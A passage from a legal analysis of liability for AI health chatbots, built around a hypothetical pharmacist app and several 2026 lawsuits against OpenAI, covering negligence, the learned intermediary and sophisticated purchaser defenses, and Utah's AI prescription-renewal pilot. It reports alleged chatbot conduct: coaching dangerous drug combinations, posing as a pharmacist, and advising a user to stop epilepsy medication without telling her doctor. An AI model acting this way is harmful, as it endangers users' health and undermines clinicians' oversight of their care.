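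The start-up would have trouble identifying anyone who meant to tell the user that Paxlovid and verapamil were safe together. Even if a later court decides that chatbot answers are speech, the companies could still be liable. Doctors pay damages for careless advice, even when it consists only of words, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court described malpractice suits as a traditional way for states to regulate professional conduct. The start-up would then have to justify giving an app that poses as a pharmacist more protection than a real pharmacist gets.

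Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the claim against Google as an alleged component maker go ahead. *AI in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says she also rejected a defense under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post, but her order contains no ruling on that defense. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. No jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

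### The suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Three suits filed in California in 2026 raise these questions about health advice. The accounts below are the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court has yet tested.

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose in May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, a year later. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss illicit drug use with him, then began coaching him through it in 2024 after a model update. They say that on the day of the overdose it recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and suggested he could add Benadryl. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that they blame his death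 on the combination of Xanax, kratom and alcohol. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and they want the court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products.

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, filed a complaint that resembles a malpractice case. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, his lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. It allegedly told him to stay in his recliner and to treat his dizzy spells as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. In July 2025 he mentioned a tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT allegedly assured him that it was "not something dangerous". Hours later, a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. His lawyers say his doctors thought immobility had probably caused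 the clot. ChatGPT had told him in October 2024 to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh, but the lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

According to ArentFox Schiff, Winters brings eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, unauthorized practice of medicine and a claim against Altman personally. He asks for damages, built-in refusals to diagnose or treat, and a pause of ChatGPT Health until independent auditors examine it. He used ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after his injury.

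The parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. Wan had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years and wanted to reduce it because she feared her memory and speech problems would make it hard to find a new job. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping over about 25 days, later sped it up, described her symptoms as part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), citing The New York Times, says chat logs show she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors, but mostly did not. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Such deaths also happen to people who take their medicine, so causation may be harder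 to prove here than in PillGuide's case.

OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that Nelson's conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that the chatbot "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that the company has kept improving how it responds in sensitive situations. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI also said, in response to Winters, that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

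The first point matters mostly to the requests for a court order, since retiring a model does not excuse an injury it has already caused. The "not a substitute" argument is stronger for a general chatbot than it would be for PillGuide, which presents itself as a pharmacist.

So far the court rulings have been procedural. In February 2026 the San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Those cases mostly concern delusions and suicide, and *Winters* has since joined them. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided in any of them whether ChatGPT is a product. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October, and the harms they describe include dangerous medical advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix,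 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. A state can pursue that charge whether or not ChatGPT is a product.

In the Nelson, Winters and Wan cases, OpenAI made both the model and the app, so it cannot blame a separate app builder for the instructions or a separate model developer for the medical errors. Even a clear ruling that ChatGPT is a defective product would therefore not settle how to divide responsibility between the start-up behind PillGuide and the company whose model it rents.

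### Claims that do not need a product

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, and that it should remain the main one. Product liability applies only when a product is sold or commercially distributed. In the open-weight variant of PillGuide, the company that trained the model might have released it for research with no commercial purpose. Product liability would then almost certainly not apply to that company, though it could still apply to the start-up that sold the app. If the release served a business strategy, it is less clear whether the company would be covered. Negligence can apply either way because it does not depend on a sale.

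Ramakrishnan also worries that product law focuses a jury on the finished product, while many of the decisions that matter in AI concern procedure, such as how long a company tested a model or what it did with a worrying result.

Proving carelessness can be expensive, however, because the evidence is in the company's files. This was one of the original reasons for strict product liability. Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing product law's rule for malfunctions, so that a jury could infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behavior alone. The answer "safe to combine", from an app that claims to be a pharmacist, would be a good candidate. This is still a proposal, although courts already allow similar inferences in some accident cases.

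Proving causation is another obstacle for victims. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability partly because a victim would have to show that the missing precaution, such as more testing, would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement once carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The appeals court allowed a finding that the overdose caused the disease, because doctors avoid excessive doses to prevent such harm. By the same logic, a start-up that never tested its app on dangerous drug combinations could not easily avoid liability by arguing that testing might have missed the one that injured the victim.

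OpenAI has shown how it would defend a negligence claim. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, it answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and built in safeguards. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That argument would be weaker in PillGuide's case, because the user named both drugs in his question and no third party's crime caused the injury.

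A court could also hold the app to a professional's standard. Under the usual rule, someone who undertakes professional work must show the skill that members of the profession normally have, and a person who claims more skill than they have can be held to the claim. The court would then ask whether a competent pharmacist would have caught the interaction, which is easy to answer. Applying the rule to software would be new. The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have instead suggested a professional standard for the people who develop AI, modeled on medical malpractice. That would help the user less for now, because AI engineers have no settled professional practice comparable to medicine's.

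The Nelson, Winters and Wan families all allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license, and Pennsylvania has sued Character Technologies over bots that allegedly posed as licensed clinicians. In many states, breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence, or at least raise a presumption of it, if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury. This rule is hard to apply to licensing laws. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a license was not evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly, though the state's legislature later made unlicensed practice evidence of negligence in medical cases. California's ban on AI that implies it holds a medical license took effect in January 2026, after the injuries to Nelson and Winters. PillGuide's user could more easily show that the app implied it was licensed, since the start-up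 built it around a pharmacist's role. He would still have to show that this caused his injury, for instance with evidence that he would have called a real pharmacist if the app had not sounded like one.

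## The learned intermediary doctrine: when warning a clinician is enough

When a patient sues a drug company for failing to warn him about a side effect, the company usually answers that it warned his doctor, and American courts generally accept this defense. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician, who is then responsible for advising the patient. If PillGuide's user complains that nobody told him the chatbot could miss dangerous drug combinations, the company that trained the model may try to use the same defense. The defense applies only to failure-to-warn claims, so he could still argue that the companies designed the app badly or tested it carelessly.

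### The rule, its reasons and its exceptions

Under Section 6(d) of the Restatement's 1998 volume on products, the maker must give reasonable warnings to the health professionals who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that no professional will be in that position.

Courts often take their reasons for the doctrine from *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals case. A prescribing doctor understands the drug, knows the patient and can weigh benefits against dangers, and the patient can't get the drug until the doctor has done so. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, adds the practical reason that drug companies had no good way to reach patients directly when courts developed the rule.

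In *Reyes*, though, the court upheld a verdict against Wyeth. Anita Reyes was eight months old when a nurse at a Texas county clinic gave her the company's oral polio vaccine, and about two weeks later she had polio. The nurse had read the warning that came with the vaccine, but nurses there did not normally pass it on, and no doctor had considered whether Anita should have the vaccine. The court ruled against Wyeth because the company had reason to know that clinics gave out its vaccine in this way. Congress largely removed this exception to the doctrine for routine childhood vaccines in 1986, when it set up a compensation program and barred claims based only on a maker's failure to warn families directly.

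Massachusetts made an exception for birth control pills in *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985). Carole MacDonald had a stroke at 26, after about three years on the pill. Ortho's leaflets warned of blood clots but did not use the word "stroke". The state's highest court reasoned that women choose the pill largely for themselves and may see a doctor about it only once a year. Most other courts have not followed the decision.

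In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered claims over Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm. Wyeth had advertised it to women on television and in magazines, and the plaintiffs said the advertisements left out side effects such as pain and scarring on removal. The court held that a company that markets a drug directly to patients must also warn them directly, but it presumed that warnings approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were adequate. The top courts of Texas and Washington State later refused to adopt this exception.

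Outside these exceptions, the defense is very strong. The Drug and Device Law Blog, which defense lawyers write, finds support for the doctrine in all fifty states. Its contributor Hudson describes a 2026 case against the device maker Rex Medical in which a federal judge in Alabama permanently dismissed the warning claims before the parties had exchanged any evidence.

### Four questions to ask of a health advisor

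Courts have had few chances to apply the doctrine to chatbots, and defense lawyers don't seem to expect much from it. *AI Enters the Exam Room* (Lanphear, 2026) lists the defenses open to companies that offer AI health tools to consumers, including weak ones such as Section 230, but not the learned intermediary doctrine.

The reasons behind the doctrine explain the omission and suggest four questions. A supplier could fairly leave the warning to someone else only if the answer to all four were yes.

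| Question | PillGuide with no reviewer | PillGuide with the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Does a licensed person review the answer? | No | Yes |
| Does that person see this patient's facts? | No | Only what the user typed, which here included both drugs |
| Can that person understand the answer and overrule it? | No | Yes, if she has enough time |
| Does the answer wait for that person? | No | Yes |

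The nurse in *Reyes* held a license, and the child could not have had the vaccine without her. But nobody expected her to make a decision about this child, so her presence didn't relieve Wyeth of its duty to warn the child's parents.

PillGuide as first described fails on every question, and so does the open-weight variant, since running the model on rented servers does not put a clinician between the model and the user. The start-up doesn't qualify as the intermediary either, though it might claim to because it read the model developer's warnings and stands between the developer and the user. It wrote its system prompt before this user opened the app, and it made no decision about him. It holds no license, and instructing the model to act as a clinical pharmacist doesn't supply one. The start-up's knowledge as a business customer might still matter to the separate defense for suppliers who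 sell to expert buyers.

Etkin and Joralemon point out that the doctrine makes the clinician responsible for passing on the warnings, a duty patients enforce through malpractice and informed consent law. A patient who loses his warning claim against the drug company can therefore still sue a doctor who did not warn him. If the start-up counted as the intermediary, PillGuide's user would lose his warning claim against the model developer and still have no professional who owed him a duty.

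The companies also get no help from the KFF and West Health polls, which suggest that most people who ask AI about their health go on to see a clinician. PillGuide's user could have read the answer, taken the tablets that evening and first seen a doctor in the emergency department. Telling users to consult a doctor has the same weakness, because the app gives its answer whether or not they do.

### What the pharmacist changes

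With a pharmacist approving every answer, the model developer has a respectable argument that warning her was enough. She is a health professional, she saw both drug names and she could have stopped the answer. Section 6(d) covers "other health-care providers" as well as prescribers, so it doesn't matter that she cannot prescribe. It might matter more that many courts have used the same doctrine to excuse ordinary pharmacists from a general duty to warn, reasoning that weighing the risks is the doctor's job. But here no doctor was involved, and her whole job was to approve the advice.

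The developer would still have to show that it gave the clinician an adequate warning. She doesn't need to be told that Paxlovid interacts with verapamil, but she may not know how often this model misses serious interactions, and a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not give her that information. A developer that had measured the model's error rate on drug interactions and not disclosed it would have a weak case for blaming her.

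The user would also have to show that a better warning would have made a difference. Xu describes how the California Supreme Court eased this burden in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a medical device. The patient need not prove that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's recommendation, only that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. If a court extended that reasoning to PillGuide, the user could argue that the pharmacist would have told him about the model's record on interactions, and that a careful person would then have called a pharmacy before taking anything.

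The doctrine gives the start-up no defense. An employer is normally liable for its employees' mistakes at work, so if the clinician was careless in approving the Paxlovid answer, the start-up is liable. Hiring her still makes the app safer and gives the model developer a possible defense.

The developer's defense could depend on how much time the pharmacist has. At the 200,000 questions a year assumed earlier, one pharmacist working 2,000 hours a year would have to approve an answer every 36 seconds. If the developer knew this, a court could reasonably find that it had reason to know she was in no position to reduce the risk. She also never speaks to the user. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, notes a similar problem with telemedicine, where warnings from a doctor who deals with patients only through online messages start to resemble a printed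 label.

### Whether a clinician can check a system nobody can inspect

Etkin and Joralemon divide AI prescribing advice into two pathways. In one, the AI advises the clinician, for example through hospital records software that flags an interaction or suggests a dose, and the physician decides what to do. The developer may then keep its protection against failure-to-warn claims. In the other, the AI advises the patient directly, so the basis for that protection disappears and the developer owes its duty to warn to the patient. The pharmacist variant falls between the two, since the user opens the app but a professional makes the final decision.

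Legal scholars disagree about whether the protection makes sense even when a physician decides. Charlotte Tschider's *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025) argues that courts that rely on FDA oversight and physicians' expertise will deny compensation to patients injured by AI devices. On this view, the clinician is not really "learned" about the product because she can't see how a model reached its answer, whereas she can read studies of a drug.

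Xu takes the argument further for language models, whose fluent answers can hide a mistake. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated, and may be as wrong as the answer. Its citations may be invented, or real but fail to support the claim. In Xu's hypothetical case, an 82-year-old patient weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function. An AI recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and supports the dose with guideline wording that does not exist. A busy doctor approves it, and the patient has a severe bleed.

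One could reply that a clinician can judge a recommendation without knowing where it came from. Doctors already do this with advice from colleagues, whose reasoning they can't inspect either, and Schweikart reports the argument that human intelligence is also a black box. Xu's own example supports this reply. Under the apixaban label, doctors should halve the dose if the patient meets at least two of three conditions (age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys). This patient meets all three, and the doctor could have checked them in less than a minute without knowing anything about the model.

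Warning a clinician works only where the clinician can check the model's answer against something independent. It works well for drug doses and interactions, which can be looked up in labels and databases. It works much less well if a model predicts from thousands of data points that a patient will develop liver cancer, since no label lists the right answer. The objection that nobody can see inside the model is therefore fairly weak for PillGuide's pharmacist, who could have caught the mistake from memory.

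The more serious difficulty is that reviewers stop checking. W. Nicholson Price (2026) writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that a growing body of research shows physicians and other providers are poorly prepared to make sure AI is safe for the patient in front of them. Xu imagines a clinic whose staff accept 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" ratings and proposes that the law treat such a system as if it had no reviewer. A 99% acceptance rate does not prove much without the error rate, because staff would be right to accept nearly all the ratings of a very accurate system. A better test is to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If PillGuide's pharmacist missed most of them, the start-up would have a reviewer in name only.

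### Asking patients what a chatbot told them

Etkin and Joralemon think chatbots may also change what doctors must do. As courts come to see AI advice as something patients commonly receive, a doctor who never asks about it may fall below the standard of care. This would be a matter of ordinary malpractice law, not the learned intermediary doctrine.

Hospital accreditation rules already require clinicians to ask about everything a patient takes, including supplements, so they should find out about drugs a patient has taken on a chatbot's advice. They may miss a drug the patient is only considering, a prescription he has stopped, or a diagnosis he has settled on. Etkin and Joralemon suggest that clinicians ask one extra question at intake, about whether the patient has used a chatbot for advice on medicines or symptoms, and that doctors note their reasoning when they accept or reject that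 advice.

Patients often don't tell their clinicians about the remedies or AI tools they use. They mention herbal and similar remedies only about a third of the time, according to research that Etkin and Joralemon cite. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% believed that most of their patients used it.

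Asking the question takes a doctor little effort, and it might have saved someone like Bowen Wan, if her parents are right that ChatGPT guided her off her epilepsy medicine. It would probably not have saved PillGuide's user, who consulted the app at home with the tablets in his hand. If courts recognize a duty to ask, companies that run chatbots will be able to blame doctors too, which seems a bad reason to adopt it. A doctor who failed to ask has still done less to cause the injury than the company whose app gave the advice.

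### When a chatbot stands where the doctor stood

Pfizer, which makes Paxlovid, is the only company in the PillGuide case that can use the doctrine in its usual form. Its prescribing information has a boxed warning about drug interactions and lists verapamil among the drugs concerned. A clinician prescribed the course that the user later found in his cupboard. The user would have a weak argument that Pfizer should warn people directly because it has reason to know they now ask chatbots instead of doctors. Patients still need a prescription, so a clinician was in a position to reduce the risk when the drug was first supplied.

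*A New Intermediary* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, goes further in the drug makers' favor. It advises them to keep relying on the doctrine and raises the possibility that an AI that replaces the physician could itself be the learned intermediary. Courts trust doctors because doctors know more about medicines than patients do, and AI may too. It also suggests that drug makers may need to publish warnings in formats that AI systems can easily use, which would be worth doing whatever happens to the doctrine.

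The doctor's knowledge was only one of the reasons in *Reyes*, however. The doctor also examined the patient, could refuse the drug and owed the patient a professional duty. A chatbot might come to know more pharmacology than most doctors, and on some tests probably already does, without meeting these other conditions. If a court accepted a chatbot as the intermediary, the drug maker would no longer have to warn the patient, only the chatbot, which the patient cannot sue.

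Utah has come closest to putting AI in the doctor's position. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which Doctronic, which offers an AI health chatbot and video visits with doctors, renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients confirm their identity and answer the chatbot's questions, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy or pass the patient to a Doctronic doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

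Doctors are meant to review Doctronic's prescription renewals closely at first and less closely later, though accounts of the schedule differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says the first 250 patients' prescriptions are reviewed before they go out and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. A co-founder of Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, and then a random 10% of the rest. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the status page of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, when ABC News reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

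As long as a doctor authorizes each renewal, the pilot does fairly well on the four questions, apart from how much the doctor knows about the patient. On that point, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. David Nau, a pharmacy professor interviewed in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the system can't.

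In the later phases the AI decides alone, but Nau says that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's promise not to take disciplinary action covers a provider who is only the renewal's named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A drug maker that relied on warning this physician would look much like Wyeth in *Reyes*. Its better argument would be that the doctor who first prescribed the drug had already weighed the risks for this patient. But the patient's health and other medicines may have changed since then, and Nau points out that the original doctor may not know about the renewal.

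Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal, which is attached to the agreement, that figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits and measures how often the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's. The AI's leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of visits. Neither number measures how well the system decides whether to renew a prescription. The pilot should provide much better evidence of that.

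Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the program. In its April letter, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state went on expanding the experiment and had pilots with three more companies by October.

Utah has relaxed its licensing rules for Doctronic, but the agreement leaves injured patients free to seek any remedy the law allows. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and Nau says the company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems the system causes. So Doctronic has taken on a doctor's legal liability as well as part of a doctor's work, which PillGuide's start-up never offered to do. It is still unclear how a court would treat a claim. Michelle Mello, a law professor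 quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because they have not yet been asked to decide.

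## The sophisticated purchaser defense: when a developer may rely on the app builder

When no pharmacist reads PillGuide's answers, the model's developer has no clinician to blame, but it can still blame the start-up, which chose the model, agreed to the developer's rules and decided what to build. The sophisticated purchaser defense sometimes lets a supplier rely on an expert buyer to know of a danger and pass on the warning. Like the learned intermediary doctrine, it applies only to failure-to-warn claims.

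### Three rules with similar names

Courts have used "sophisticated purchaser defense" and several other names for rules that work differently. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of California called the terminology "notoriously confusing".

The sophisticated user rule applies when the injured person should already have known of the danger. William Johnson, a California air-conditioning technician, heated pipes that contained leftover refrigerant, which can turn into poisonous phosgene gas. He blamed the gas for his lung disease and sued American Standard, which had made part of the cooling system, for not warning him. Johnson said he had never heard of phosgene, but in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the Supreme Court of California ruled for the company because he held the highest federal certification in his field, and technicians with that training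 should know about the gas.

PillGuide's user doesn't belong to any such trade. The developer might argue that everybody now knows chatbots make mistakes, just as they know a slingshot can injure an eye (the subject of an older California case that the *Johnson* court relied on). But that general knowledge doesn't tell a man with two boxes of tablets that the answer he got is wrong, and an app that calls itself a pharmacist gives him a reason to trust it. The rule would help the developer much more if the user were a hospital pharmacist.

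The bulk supplier rule protects companies that deliver materials by the tankload to a business that repackages or processes them. In 1989 an explosion at Gotham Ink, a factory in Massachusetts, killed two workers, one of whom had been pumping toluene, a flammable solvent, into a rusty drum, apparently without the grounding clips that prevent sparks. The suppliers had sent Gotham safety sheets about static electricity and reusing empty drums, and the jury found for them. In *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp* (2001), Chief Justice Marshall of the state's highest court upheld the verdict. Toluene goes into both gasoline and printing ink, and Marshall thought a duty to warn every end user directly would be "crushingly" burdensome.

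The sophisticated intermediary rule is broader because it does not depend on bulk delivery, and it fits PillGuide best. Special Electric, the defendant in *Webb*, brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville in the 1970s. Johns-Manville was the country's largest maker of asbestos products and had known of the health hazards since the 1930s. William Webb handled Johns-Manville pipes as a warehouseman and driver, and in 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric argued that it did not have to warn such a knowledgeable buyer. The court agreed that a supplier can sometimes rely on its buyer to warn users, but it let the jury's verdict against Special Electric stand because nobody had shown that Johns-Manville knew how much more toxic crocidolite was than other asbestos.

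The choice of rule can decide a case. In *Taylor v. American Chemistry Council* (2009), Judge Lipez of the federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law to the death of a Monsanto worker who had breathed vinyl chloride for years. Lipez treated Monsanto as the sophisticated user, so its suppliers owed no warning. They did not have to show that they had reasonably relied on Monsanto to warn its workers, which Massachusetts requires only under the bulk supplier rule. A model developer may want to argue that the start-up's knowledge likewise ends its own duty to PillGuide's users. But Monsanto employed the man who died and had a duty to keep his workplace safe, while the start-up only sells an app to strangers, so a court may reject that argument.

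### What the developer would have to prove

Under *Webb*, the supplier must prove that it adequately warned its buyer, or that it knew the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the product's users.

Two of the seven justices objected to excusing a supplier because its buyer "should be" aware of the danger. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote that warning a direct customer is almost no burden, because the warning can go in the sales contract or on the packaging. This objection is even stronger for a model developer, which already sends its customers technical documentation and can quickly email all of them.

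The defense also requires actual reliance, which is easy to overlook. Special Electric never tried to show that it had counted on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. The court said a jury could infer reliance from the companies' dealings with each other, but it found nothing in the record to support that inference. A developer that had never heard of PillGuide would have a similar problem. It could point to any terms requiring customers to warn their users, but it would struggle to show that it relied on this start-up in particular.

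For reasonable reliance, courts look to comment n of section 388 in the Restatement's second edition, from 1965. The comment gives no fixed rule. It asks whether the supplier had reasonable assurance that the information would reach the people whose safety depended on it, and it accepts that modern life would be intolerable if nobody could count on others to do their jobs. Marshall repeats a list of six factors that earlier courts drew from it:

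- how dangerous the product is
- what people use it for
- the form of any warnings
- how reliable the buyer is as a channel for warnings
- the size of the risk
- the burden of warning every user directly

The 1998 Restatement reduces the factors to how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether warning users directly is feasible and effective.

Suppliers can get this defense before a jury and still lose. In *Tilton v. Union Oil Company of California*, a Massachusetts worker cut into a drum with a torch and the toluene left inside exploded. An appeals court threw out his first verdict because the jury should have heard about the bulk supplier rule. A second jury also found for him, and Judge Green upheld that verdict.

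### A hospital, a start-up and a hobbyist

Suppose a developer supplies the same model through the same API to three customers. A hospital system uses it to help its staff pharmacists. The start-up behind PillGuide uses it to answer the public. A hobbyist, whom the developer knows only by an email address and a payment card, spends a weekend building a free bot called Ask the Chemist.

| Factor | Hospital system | Start-up | Hobbyist |
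|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Supports pharmacists, who decide | Answers patients | Answers anyone who finds it |
| Reliability of the buyer | Licensed staff and a reputation to check | No clinician, and a reason to play down errors | Unknown |
| Form of the warning | Contract, briefing, perhaps test results | Online terms and documentation | Online terms, possibly unread |
| Size of the risk | Lower, since a pharmacist can catch a mistake | High | High for each answer, though probably few users |
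| Burden of warning users directly | Low, and seldom necessary | Low | Low |
| Did the developer check the buyer? | Usually, before signing | Probably not | No |

The developer has a good defense if the hospital's pharmacists approve a bad answer, because they can look up drug interactions and the hospital has its own duty to patients. But the developer could still lose if only it knew about the danger. If its tests showed that a new version missed twice as many interactions as the old one, the hospital would be in Johns-Manville's position, knowing that models make mistakes but not how much worse this version was.

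How much a buyer can find out for itself depends on whether it knows what to test. Under the figures assumed earlier, one PillGuide answer in 2,000 misses a serious interaction. If the start-up tried 200 ordinary questions before launch, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake. It would need about 6,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if only one question in 20 involves a dangerous pair of drugs, the model misses one dangerous pair in 100, and a tester who asked only about dangerous pairs would need about 300 questions for the same 95% chance. A pharmacist could draw up that list from a standard reference, so the start-up should have known about the problem and could have found it with little effort. The hobbyist may not know which pairs to ask about.

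That helps the developer show that the start-up should have known about the danger, but not that the developer could reasonably trust the start-up to tell anyone about it. Comment n recognizes that a manufacturer may keep quiet about a dangerous ingredient if a warning would make its product less attractive, and few people would choose a pharmacist app that disclosed how often it missed drug interactions.

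The developer also knows things that a customer's tests would not reveal, including how the new version compares with earlier ones and what complaints other health apps have drawn. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's highest court, in adopting a similar rule, looked for a sophisticated party or one with knowledge "equal to that of the supplier". A hospital can be sophisticated about medicines and still know much less about the model than its developer does.

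Suppliers of raw materials usually win the argument about direct warnings, because a worker won't see their label on toluene once someone has poured it into another drum. But when a developer sells access to a model through an API, the model still writes the words the user reads. The developer could train it to tell people to check drug combinations with a pharmacist, although the app builder's instructions might suppress the advice. The answers would also become longer and more cautious, and the *Johnson* court worried that too many warnings lead people to ignore them, which is a reason to reserve warnings for dangerous subjects. Medication safety is one of those subjects, yet Sharma and her colleagues found disclaimers rarest there.

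### The usage policy as a warning

A developer's usage policy is its best evidence that it warned the start-up, so the wording matters. In the version of OpenAI's policy in force since November 20, 2026, the clause on licensed advice is aimed more clearly at app builders than the 2025 clause was, but it no longer mentions medicine. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, quotes the 2025 clause, which included the phrase "such as legal or medical advice". A start-up must work out for itself whether telling someone that two drugs are compatible requires a license, and state laws differ on this. The policy's ban on implying that the AI has professional credentials is much easier to apply, and PillGuide breaks it by introducing itself as a pharmacist.

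Anthropic's more specific policy requires review for "recommending, starting, stopping, or adjusting a treatment or medication", and the qualified reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the advice. General information about how a treatment works is exempt if the app doesn't apply it to the individual's circumstances. PillGuide told a man who takes verapamil that he could add Paxlovid, and most readers would call that a recommendation about his medication. The start-up might reply that an interaction between two drugs is a general fact. Under an earlier notice, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, the requirements for high-risk uses applied to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses. The rules have thus been strictest where users receive the model's output without a trained intermediary.

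A 2025 version of Google's Gemini API terms barred customers from using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. Meta's 2024 policy for its open-weight Llama 3 models prohibited the unlicensed practice of medicine and required anyone using the models to tell end users about known dangers of their system. The disclosure rule would help a developer most with this defense, because it requires the app builder to give the warnings that the developer must rely on it to give.

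All four clauses would inform the start-up that it was breaking a rule, but none states how likely the model is to miss a drug interaction. The law usually expects a warning to explain the danger as well as forbid the conduct. The safety sheet for Johnson's refrigerant, for instance, said that heat could make it release toxic gases. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, a help page for app builders, comes closer to such a warning. It says that the company's safety features are "not failsafe", calls its customers "a second line of defense" and recommends professional review of sensitive information before consumers see it, but it gives no error rates.

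The vinyl chloride case has a better example of a warning. In 1973 the industry's safety sheet still recommended keeping the chemical below 500 parts per million in the air. According to Lipez, Dow mailed the sheet to its customers with a sticker reporting that an expert body had lowered its limit to 200 and that Dow kept its own plants to an average of 50. A covering letter advised customers to adopt 50 as well and offered to help them reach it. A model developer could do the same by publishing how often each version misses serious interactions, describing the checks it uses in its own health product and explaining how to add them. Developers do publish scores on medical tests when they release models, but these scores average many kinds of question, so readers learn little from them about one dangerous kind.

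The vinyl chloride sheet also shows how documentation goes out of date. Dow's scientists found liver damage in laboratory animals at 100 parts per million in 1959, but the trade association did not revise the sheet until 1972, and the revision kept the limit at 500. If a developer learns from one customer's complaints that its model handles blood pressure drugs badly, it needs to tell its other customers before the next model comes out.

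### When the developer lets a breach continue

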